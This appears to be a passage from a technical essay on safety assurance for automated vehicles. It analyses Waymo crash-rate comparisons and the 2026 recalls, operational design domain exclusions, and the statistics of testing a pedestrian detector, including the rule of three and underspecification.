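*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) provides some evidence against applying the proportions of human crash types to automated vehicles. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash narratives into the categories of the federal police-report sample. From 2021 to 2024, the share of driverless vehicles' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough for a police report. For single-vehicle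 crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result looks firmer because correcting for the model's errors made the difference larger. For turns across a path, an upper bound that did not rely on the model's labels failed to confirm the difference in every comparison.

An automated vehicle can also cause harm in ways that categories of human crashes don't cover. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which dragged the pedestrian along. A pre-crash typology describes only what led up to a collision, so an engineer could have covered every scenario in it without considering what the car would do with a person underneath.

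### Severity and exposure

The reconstructed speeds in GIDAS can support the severity ratings in the hazard analysis. The shuttle's engineers could look up how badly cars injured pedestrians at 10, 20 and 40 km/h, instead of assuming S3 for every pedestrian crash. They would have to check that the cars resembled the shuttle, since a tall flat front strikes a different part of the body than a low bonnet does.

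Exposure is harder to obtain, because a crash database records only the situations that ended in a crash. Suppose 30% of the city's pedestrian crashes happen in the dark. If only 10% of all crossings happen in the dark, a crossing in the dark is 3.9 times as dangerous as one in daylight. If 30% do, the risk is the same in both. The crash records would be identical in either case, so the engineers also need counts of people crossing at different hours, from traffic surveys or their own recordings.

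Injury figures from driverless fleets need a further correction because many of the cars are empty. In Jang's comparison, 28% of the driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, against 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When he counted only driverless vehicles with people aboard, the share rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. The shuttle carries standing passengers, so its engineers should not use the 28% figure.

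### Driverless fleets and human drivers

Most of the published comparisons concern Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, analyses 56.7 million driverless miles. It sorts crashes into eleven groups and derives human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to eWeek's summary of the results, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer cyclist and motorcycle crashes.

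eWeek omits the confidence intervals, which matter most for rare outcomes. On a later version of its own safety page, Waymo reported 0.01 crashes with serious or worse injuries per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. A rate of 0.01 means one such crash in 100 million miles, so the comparison depends on very few events.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, offer an independent check. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, and their study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Some of their results follow, with crash rates per million miles and 95% confidence intervals for the ratios:

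| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, rate | Human, rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that a driver would probably report to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Vehicle rear-ends another | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle rear-ends it | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
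| Vehicle and cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 (no interval given) |

The baseline used police-reported crashes and mileage from the same urban areas and years as Waymo's driving. It excluded freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver. It was not matched for time of day or type of vehicle.

Waymo drove more than half of these miles in Phoenix, whereas the pooled human rate weights each city by how much people drive there. Correcting for this changes the result little. At each city's human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, compared with the 68% that Teoh and colleagues report. The choice of streets within each city could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Without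 mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

The result also depends on judgements about what a reasonable person would report to the police. The three researchers read the companies' narratives and excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but this would have compared scratches with police-reported crashes. The two rates would be equal if about 139 of the 308 exclusions were wrong. Across all companies, the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. Adding back 16% of Waymo's exclusions gives a total of about 113 crashes, and a rate still 44% below the human one.

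Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues handle the same problem in part by adding an estimate of the crashes that human drivers never report. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that US drivers failed to report over half of all crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries. They call the adjustment reasonable but note that it assumes the unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that companies must report. Teoh and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on this assumption and also finds a large reduction, so the adjustment alone is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage.

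*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, which could explain some of that difference, but Waymo also had 90% fewer claims than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles.

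Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, and nobody was aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Kusano and colleagues consider exposing fewer people to harm a real benefit. Teoh and colleagues agree but say the benefit could shrink or reverse if driverless taxis add traffic. They also caution that crashing less than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", since the human rate includes drunk and distracted driving.

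### One detector, one software version

The line of the table most relevant to a pedestrian detector is based on one crash. Its interval ranges from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers to 69% more. The absence of fatal crashes is even weaker evidence, because a fleet with the human rate would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

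Even a precise crash rate would measure the whole vehicle, including its lidar, planner and speed limits, and not just the camera detector. Suppose the lidar and radar in the hypothetical shuttle detect 99% of the people the camera misses. In 100,000 encounters, a camera detector that meets the 0.1% target leaves one person whom no sensor detects. A detector that misses 0.3% leaves three, and some of those three will step out of the way. The fleet's crash count would therefore hardly reveal that the detector's miss rate was three times the target.

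The results also mix software versions, because Waymo changed its software during the years studied. Outsiders cannot sort the crashes by version if the company keeps the version field confidential. A developer who wants to apply the record to a new version must argue that the changes have not made the software less safe, or collect a new record for that version.

Collecting this evidence again for a new version takes a long time. If a fleet drives n million miles without a certain kind of crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such crashes is about 3/n per million miles. A new version would therefore have to drive about 36 million miles without a police-reportable pedestrian crash before its developers could claim a lower rate than human drivers. That is close to the roughly 40 million driverless miles that Waymo's entire fleet drove in 2024.

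A bad result can be useful much sooner. If the shuttle's safety argument predicts one undetected pedestrian in 100,000 encounters and the fleet fails to detect three in its first 10,000, the engineers have a strong reason to doubt the argument, whatever the human crash rate is. They can then examine the recordings to find out which part failed.

### Hazards without a crash record

Companies write the narratives in the federal reports and may leave out important details. The structured fields named a police agency in 512 crashes, but Jang's language model labelled 240 of them not reportable. In 237 of those 240, the narrative never mentioned the police. The model's labels also tended to match the company's account of who hit whom. The recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven.

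The structured fields can also mislead. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Companies often tow a car because it cannot resume driving by itself, for example after a knock to a sensor, so a tow is a poor measure of severity in these data. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, objects that the 2025 order does little about companies that fail to report crashes.

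Better crash reporting would still leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In late 2025, Waymo formally declared a safety defect in its driving software and corrected it, a process called a recall, after its cars drove past such buses. Cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded many of the violations.

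NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company need not report that its car drove past a stopped school bus without touching anyone. In a fleet comparison, those miles would count as crash-free. Engineers would find little warning in databases of human crashes either, because most drivers stop for school buses and collisions with children there are rare. The same is true of any hazard that people handle well and a machine might not. For these hazards, the shuttle's engineers would learn more by going through the traffic code and asking what would happen if the shuttle broke each rule.

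In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses, citing the burden on companies, and noted that it also relies on complaints and media reports. Developers have better information about their own fleets. The shuttle's team could log every traffic violation, every emergency stop and every time a pedestrian jumps back, and review the video each week. One recording of the shuttle passing a stopped school bus would be enough reason to add that hazard to the list.

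## Exclude the uses the system is not meant for

For each hazard on their list, the shuttle's engineers can either show that the shuttle handles it or keep the shuttle away from it. Keeping it away reduces the conditions in which they must show that the shuttle is safe, but only if the shuttle stays out of the excluded conditions.

### What the engineers must show

Suppose the safety argument contains the sentence "The shuttle does not operate in dense fog." An assessor should accept it only if the engineers can show that

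- they have stated the boundary in terms that someone can measure;
- the shuttle or its operators prevent it from crossing the boundary, or detect the crossing when it happens;
- whatever the shuttle does next is itself safe.

"Dense fog" fails the first test, because two people at the same bus stop may disagree about it. "Visibility below 150 m" passes, since anyone with a visibility meter can check it. (The figure is invented, like the shuttle.)

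Real boundaries are often vaguer. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the operational design domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for the company's driverless taxis in November 2025. Within the permitted areas, the domain includes all types of road, including freeways, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Waymo may use exact thresholds internally, but an outsider couldn't tell from this wording whether a car on a street with one icy bend had left its domain.

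Operators can keep the shuttle out of conditions it isn't meant for by leaving it in the depot when the forecast is bad, or by removing a street from its map. Neither measure relies on the shuttle's sensors, but the first relies on the forecast. Fog may still form over the river after the shuttle has left, so the shuttle also needs a way to recognise fog by itself.

Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" when they meet conditions outside their limits. This is a stable state, usually stationary, in which the risk of a crash is as low as the circumstances allow. Stopping isn't always safe. If the shuttle halts in its lane in fog, the driver behind may see it too late. The engineers might instead have it creep to the next lay-by at 10 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in about 2 m. What is safe for one vehicle can also cause trouble when a whole fleet does it at once.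 CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

### How much fog leaks through

No exclusion is perfectly tight, but engineers can estimate how many misses leak through it:

added misses = f × u × m

Here f is the share of encounters that occur in fog, u is the share of foggy conditions the shuttle fails to recognise, and m is the share of people the detector misses in that unrecognised fog.

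For the invented shuttle, suppose that 1% of encounters occur in fog, that the shuttle fails to recognize 5% of foggy conditions, and that its detector misses 5% of people in fog. With the exclusion, the shuttle drives only in the fog it fails to recognize, so it misses people in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025%, of encounters. Without the exclusion, it would drive in all the fog and miss people in 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, of encounters. Over a million encounters, the exclusion reduces the number of people missed from 500 to 25.

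The target allows the detector to miss 0.1% of all encounters. The exclusion reduces the share of that allowance taken up by misses in fog from half to a fortieth, so the engineers can permit nearly twice as many misses in clear weather.

The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, so that the detector misses people no more often in fog that the shuttle fails to recognise than in fog generally. This is doubtful if both functions use the same camera. Suppose the fog software looks for blurred edges in the distance. On an unlit street at night it may find no edges and report no fog, and the detector will also work poorly there. If the detector misses 40% of people in unrecognised fog, the leak is 0.02%, eight times the first estimate. If it misses everyone, the leak is 0.05% and the exclusion has achieved nothing. The calculation could also overestimate the leak, because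 the fog that the shuttle fails to recognise may be mainly thin, with people still easy to see.

A slow response also adds to the leak. Suppose each spell of fog lasts 40 minutes and the shuttle needs two minutes to recognise it and get off the road. The shuttle is then exposed to about another 5% of foggy encounters, which nearly doubles the leak, to about 0.0049%.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo owns all the vehicles it recalls and corrects them by changing their software or restricting where they drive. Each recall in 2026 may have happened because an exclusion was missing, because the car failed to detect that it had crossed a boundary, or because it detected the crossing and kept driving.

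On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. TNW (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, and reports no injuries. The car had detected the water, so better sensing alone would not have helped. On faster roads, the software had no reliable rule for stopping at water that might be impassable.

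The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where flooding was more likely on faster roads, so the cars did not have to assess the water. NHTSA accepted this only as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the actual remedy. In May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either Waymo had failed to enforce the April restrictions on those streets, or the restrictions were too narrow to cover them.

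Freeway construction caused the next recall. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The cars did not recognise the signs, so these crossings went undetected. But the closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have blocked the ramps on its maps without relying on the cars to recognise the signs.

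Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone and/or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a failure to detect the closure and the second a failure to enforce it, because a planner that weighs staying out of a closed lane against other goals will sometimes enter it. An absolute ban would also be dangerous, since an empty closed lane may be the best escape from a skidding truck. The planner needs a strong preference against entering, and a rule to slow down once the car is inside.

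Waymo's remedy included both. In the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo described software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to assist. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the new software.

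TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* draws a harsher conclusion from the same events. It argues that construction is an everyday feature of American freeways, so a service that cannot reliably detect it was not ready for them. On this view, Waymo removed an exclusion too early when it began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Incidents the following autumn support this criticism. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in crash statistics.

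Two incidents led the California DMV to bar Waymo on 11 November from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard". On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and on 6 November, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to the Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV complained that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, CBS News reports. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes this as the second freeway pause of the year, after one in May. Waymo's own report also covers the restrictions that followed the Phoenix incidents.

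By November, closed lanes were already excluded and Waymo had installed software meant to keep its cars out of them, but cars still entered them. Waymo attributes the incidents to "unusual circumstances", so it is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on. The DMV's restriction replaced this boundary with one that is easier to detect. A car must recognise a closed lane from cones and signs that workers may have put out an hour earlier, whereas its map shows which roads are freeways. But the restriction also rules out the many freeway trips that would have encountered no construction. The DMV will lift it only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations.

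The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May in which a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Like the software in Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier movements, Waymo's software failed to use something it had already observed.

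Exclusion can do little about this hazard, because an officer may step into any intersection without notice, so Waymo had to make its cars handle it. Authorities can help in larger emergencies. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can close an area to automated vehicles during an incident, and any already inside must leave.

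The numbers and dates in reports of these recalls are easy to confuse:

| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents in 2026 | Waymo's report to NHTSA | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April | 30 April | Restrictions the same day; final remedy still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April to 18 May | 12 June | Software in all driverless vehicles by 29 June |
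| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 1 October to 9 November | 19 November | No freeway driving; final remedy still in development in late November |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488 | 8 May | 19 November | Software update complete by 6 November |

The vehicle counts overlap heavily, so adding them up would count many cars several times. The June count is higher than the flooding count, even though it omits Waymo's sixth-generation system, because Waymo counted vehicles up to 19 May instead of 20 April. At least 80 driverless vehicles must have joined the fleet between those dates. The Machine Record notes that one press report gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, probably by repeating the June figure.

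The published forms for the first two recalls bear submission dates of 6 May and 17 June, but TNW dates the flooding report to 30 April, and NHTSA's letter to Waymo dates the construction report to 12 June. The longest gap was in the traffic-control case, where the recall came more than six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes this partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how driverless taxis should respond to manual traffic control. An assessor who relied only on recall notices would have learned of the problem after Waymo had fixed it.

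### People who ignore the limits

Fog and floods are environmental limits. The vehicle's design does not affect how often they occur, and engineers can estimate their frequency from weather records. Foreseeable misuse is harder to exclude because people learn what a system lets them do. If the shuttle waits whenever somebody holds its door, passengers will hold it for friends. A teenager may ride on the rear bumper, and a dispatcher under pressure may send the shuttle down an unmapped street to get round a blocked one.

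People can ignore a warning sign, so the engineers have to ask the same questions about each misuse that they asked about fog. They could shape the rear of the shuttle so that nobody can stand on the bumper, which removes the need to detect anyone there. They could have the shuttle reject any route from the dispatcher that goes outside its map. If a sensor detects an overloaded cabin, the shuttle could stay at the stop, provided that it doesn't strand its passengers in the middle of a junction.

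The best-known case is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road at all times, so driving without paying attention is an unintended use. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla let drivers use the system widely but did too little to keep them attentive, and that drivers expected the system to do more than it could.

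It was hard to measure whether drivers were using the system as intended. Tesla's cars estimated a driver's attention largely from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. The system was meant mainly for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch on its automatic steering elsewhere.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Crashes continued after the update, so when NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened a recall query, which examines whether a completed recall has solved the problem. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse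 it. The query was still open a year later.

NHTSA has since opened a recall query into Waymo as well. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that may still pass stopped school buses. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. In both cases, releasing an update did not settle whether the company had corrected the behaviour.

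### Can words hide the risk?

Critics can fairly object that exclusions make it easy to hide untested risk. A team can exclude fog from the system's domain, then stop testing in fog and stop counting the people its detector misses there. The reported miss rate falls, although the street is no safer.

Engineers can test how reliably an exclusion is enforced, often with far less data than they would need to show that the detector works in the excluded condition. Suppose a visibility meter beside the shuttle's route registers fog on 60 separate mornings, and the shuttle recognises it on all 60. By the rule used earlier for fleets without crashes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of fog that the shuttle fails to recognise is about 3/60, or 5%. If 1% of encounters occur in fog, then at most 0.05% of encounters involve a missed person in unrecognised fog, even if the detector misses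 everyone there. This bound therefore does not require the assumption of independence. To show directly that the detector misses no more than 0.1% of people in fog, the team would need about 3,000 foggy encounters without a miss.

Sixty foggy mornings may still take two or three years to collect. They must also resemble later foggy mornings, and each must count as one observation, even if the shuttle records thousands of images. Engineers could collect data faster by producing artificial fog on a test track, but they would then have to show that the shuttle detects it no more easily than real fog.

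The test also needs a reference independent of the shuttle. The visibility meter provides one for fog, and the road authority's list of planned works could provide one for construction. Waymo could compare such a list with its cars' routes and calculate what share of closures they respected. Nobody has a complete list of the lanes that police or road crews close at a few minutes' notice, so Waymo's developers would have to stage these closures on a track or look for them in recordings. TNW reports that more than 20 cities are planned for 2026, so the developers would have to do this for many local ways of closing a road.

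Between the June update and 9 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 times. Outsiders cannot calculate how well the exclusion worked because they don't know how many closures the cars passed correctly. The shuttle's team can avoid this problem by logging every encounter in fog, including those outside the permitted domain, and counting each person missed there against the 0.1% target.

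## Test the component on held-out data

Once the engineers have decided where and when the hypothetical shuttle may drive, they can measure how often its detector misses people there. They record encounters with people, hold some of the recordings out of training, and test the trained network on them. They should hold out whole days of driving rather than random frames. If one frame of a woman at a crossing is in the training data and the next frame is in the test data, the two images will be nearly identical, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

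A held-out test supports a claim about further encounters drawn the same way as the test set. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists the measured failure rate as the first of four categories of evidence. He divides the number of inputs on which the component breaks its guarantee by the number that meet the stated assumptions. For the shuttle, this is misses divided by encounters. Burton warns that this rate only approximates the failure rate in operation, because nobody can fully describe how likely each situation on the street is.

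### The rule of three

Suppose the detector misses nobody in n encounters. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This rule gave the earlier limits for fleets without crashes and for foggy mornings. With 3,000 encounters and no misses, the bound is 0.1%, the shuttle's target.

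The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector that misses 0.1% of people or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A detector that misses only 0.05%, half of what the target permits, would also usually fail, because it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss.

Teams therefore run larger tests and allow some misses. The upper bound is then the miss rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no more misses than the test found. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one miss, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten.

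### Day and night

The shuttle's invented test set contains 20,000 encounters:

| Encounters | Misses | Measured rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 by day | 9 | 0.05% | 0.087% |
| 2,000 by night | 8 | 0.40% | 0.72% |
| 20,000 in all | 17 | 0.085% | 0.13% |

The combined rate is below the 0.1% target, but its upper bound is above the target, so the test neither supports nor refutes the claim. With 20,000 encounters, the test would have supported the claim only if the detector had missed 12 or fewer. If the true rate is 0.085%, the team would need about 120,000 encounters for an even chance of showing that the detector meets the target.

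The separate rows are more informative than the combined figure. At night, even the 95% lower bound is 0.2%, twice the target, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. This doesn't show in the combined figure because only a tenth of the test encounters took place at night. The engineers would also have to reweight that figure for a service with a different share of night driving.

### Why road miles add up so slowly

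In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to whole vehicles. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles cause no more deaths per mile, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 50 million driverless Waymo miles without a fatal crash are less than a fifth of the required distance.

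The figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person died, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, it would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet that injured nobody could show that it matches the human injury rate in about 4 million miles.

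Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the scale of the problem. He calculates that automated vehicles need only millions of miles in the United States and China to meet a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where conventional cars already have very few fatal crashes. But by the rule of three, ten million miles without a death leave an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Unless his "millions" means hundreds of millions, Young must be answering a different question from Kalra and Paddock.

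Testing the component takes far fewer trials than measuring the death rate, because missed pedestrians are much more common than deaths. However, a component test does not measure how often lidar and radar fail at the same time as the camera.

### Frames from the same drive

The rule of three multiplies the probabilities of n trials together, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because the image hardly changes between them. A detector that misses a man in a dark coat will probably miss him again a thirtieth of a second later. At 90 frames per approach, 3,000 frames come from about 33 approaches. If all frames of an approach have the same result, the upper bound is about 9% instead of 0.1%.

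Real recordings usually lie between these extremes. If results within each group of m observations have correlation ρ, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 90 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 66 independent ones.

The shuttle's team avoids most of this problem by counting encounters. But encounters on the same drive still share the weather and perhaps a dirty lens. If each drive contains 20 encounters with a correlation of 0.05, the 20,000 encounters provide about as much information as 10,300 independent ones, and the combined upper bound rises from 0.13% to about 0.15%. The engineers can account for this by resampling whole drives when they calculate the bound.

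Published driving results often rely on a small number of failures from closely spaced images. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a path planner on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and reports that it lowered the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.12%. Over the 5,119 observations evaluated, this is a fall from roughly twelve collisions to six, which could well be chance even if the collisions were independent. The observations are half a second apart, so several collisions may come from the same traffic situation.

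### Equal scores, different networks

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Models are underspecified, so networks with equal test scores can perform differently in other conditions. The main evidence for this comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the chance parts of training, such as the initial weights. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. These copies differed only in the seed and in how the researchers set the starting values for this last stage.

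All the copies were then given two stress tests, which cover behaviour that an ordinary test does not. ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded versions of the ImageNet test photographs. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the most severe level of degradation.

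| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, which suggests that the models are underspecified. The lower averages alone wouldn't show this, because the copies would all have failed alike if they had learned the same misleading cue from the training data. A copy's ordinary score also predicted its results on degraded images poorly, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. On ObjectNet the correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, and only the BiT figure was clearly above zero.

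The seed affected accuracy much less than the change in the images did. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 copies' average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while individual copies typically differed from that average by 2.4 points. Still, the shuttle's target is so strict that a one-point difference between copies would be ten times the entire allowance.

Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues resembles a change of camera in a vehicle. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and compared two of them closely. The two copies' confidence scores were about equally reliable for the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly in reliability for a fifth type that was not in the data. Developers who tested only on the first four types could not have told which copy to keep.

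### What later experiments add

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately trained models to rely on different features. Three of their models, which answered questions about photographs, agreed on most training and validation examples while using different visual clues. Teney and colleagues conclude that a score from familiar conditions cannot identify the best model for new ones without further assumptions. One such assumption might be that a pedestrian's shape matters and the colour of their clothes does not.

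Other results limit how widely the finding applies. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real changes of place, time or population, reports an average standard deviation of 2.0% in familiar conditions and 2.6% in new ones, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The difference may be small because each dataset includes training data from several sources and a validation set from new conditions for choosing between models. If so, the shuttle's developers would benefit from recording in several cities. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also found little variation between seeds in either familiar or new conditions, but it used tabular data instead of images.

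Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether small differences in ordinary test scores reflect real differences between models. He trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of copies that scored best on one half scored only 0.02% better than average on the other, so most of the apparent difference was luck with particular images. Jordan did find real differences between copies when the test data came from different conditions than the training data.

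His result is a warning against training many copies and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose the shuttle's team trains 20 copies, each with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1%. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through 3,000 encounters without a miss is 64%. The team could present that copy's perfect score as evidence, although the copy is no better than the rest.

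The seed can greatly affect a driving model's performance, but does not always do so. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a model that learns by imitating recorded driving. Its success rate in dense simulated traffic varied by up to 42% across twelve training runs with different seeds. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only to 38% in dense traffic. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that the best seed for the same model had twice the success rate of the worst, even with ImageNet training.

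Results for more recent models also vary between runs. *PRISM* (2026) compares models mainly by the distance between planned and recorded paths because collision rates differed so much between runs, although there were only two runs per model. A safety argument needs the collision rate, even if path distance may be a sensible way to rank planners. In closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions affect what happens next, Li and colleagues report a driving score of 96.52 ± 0.65 over three seeds. Their model's average advantage of 0.60 points over a simpler version is within that variation.

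In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs of the planner differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. This is good evidence that the benchmark score is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the three planners would behave alike in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues' copies also scored almost equally on the ordinary test, yet they behaved differently when conditions changed.

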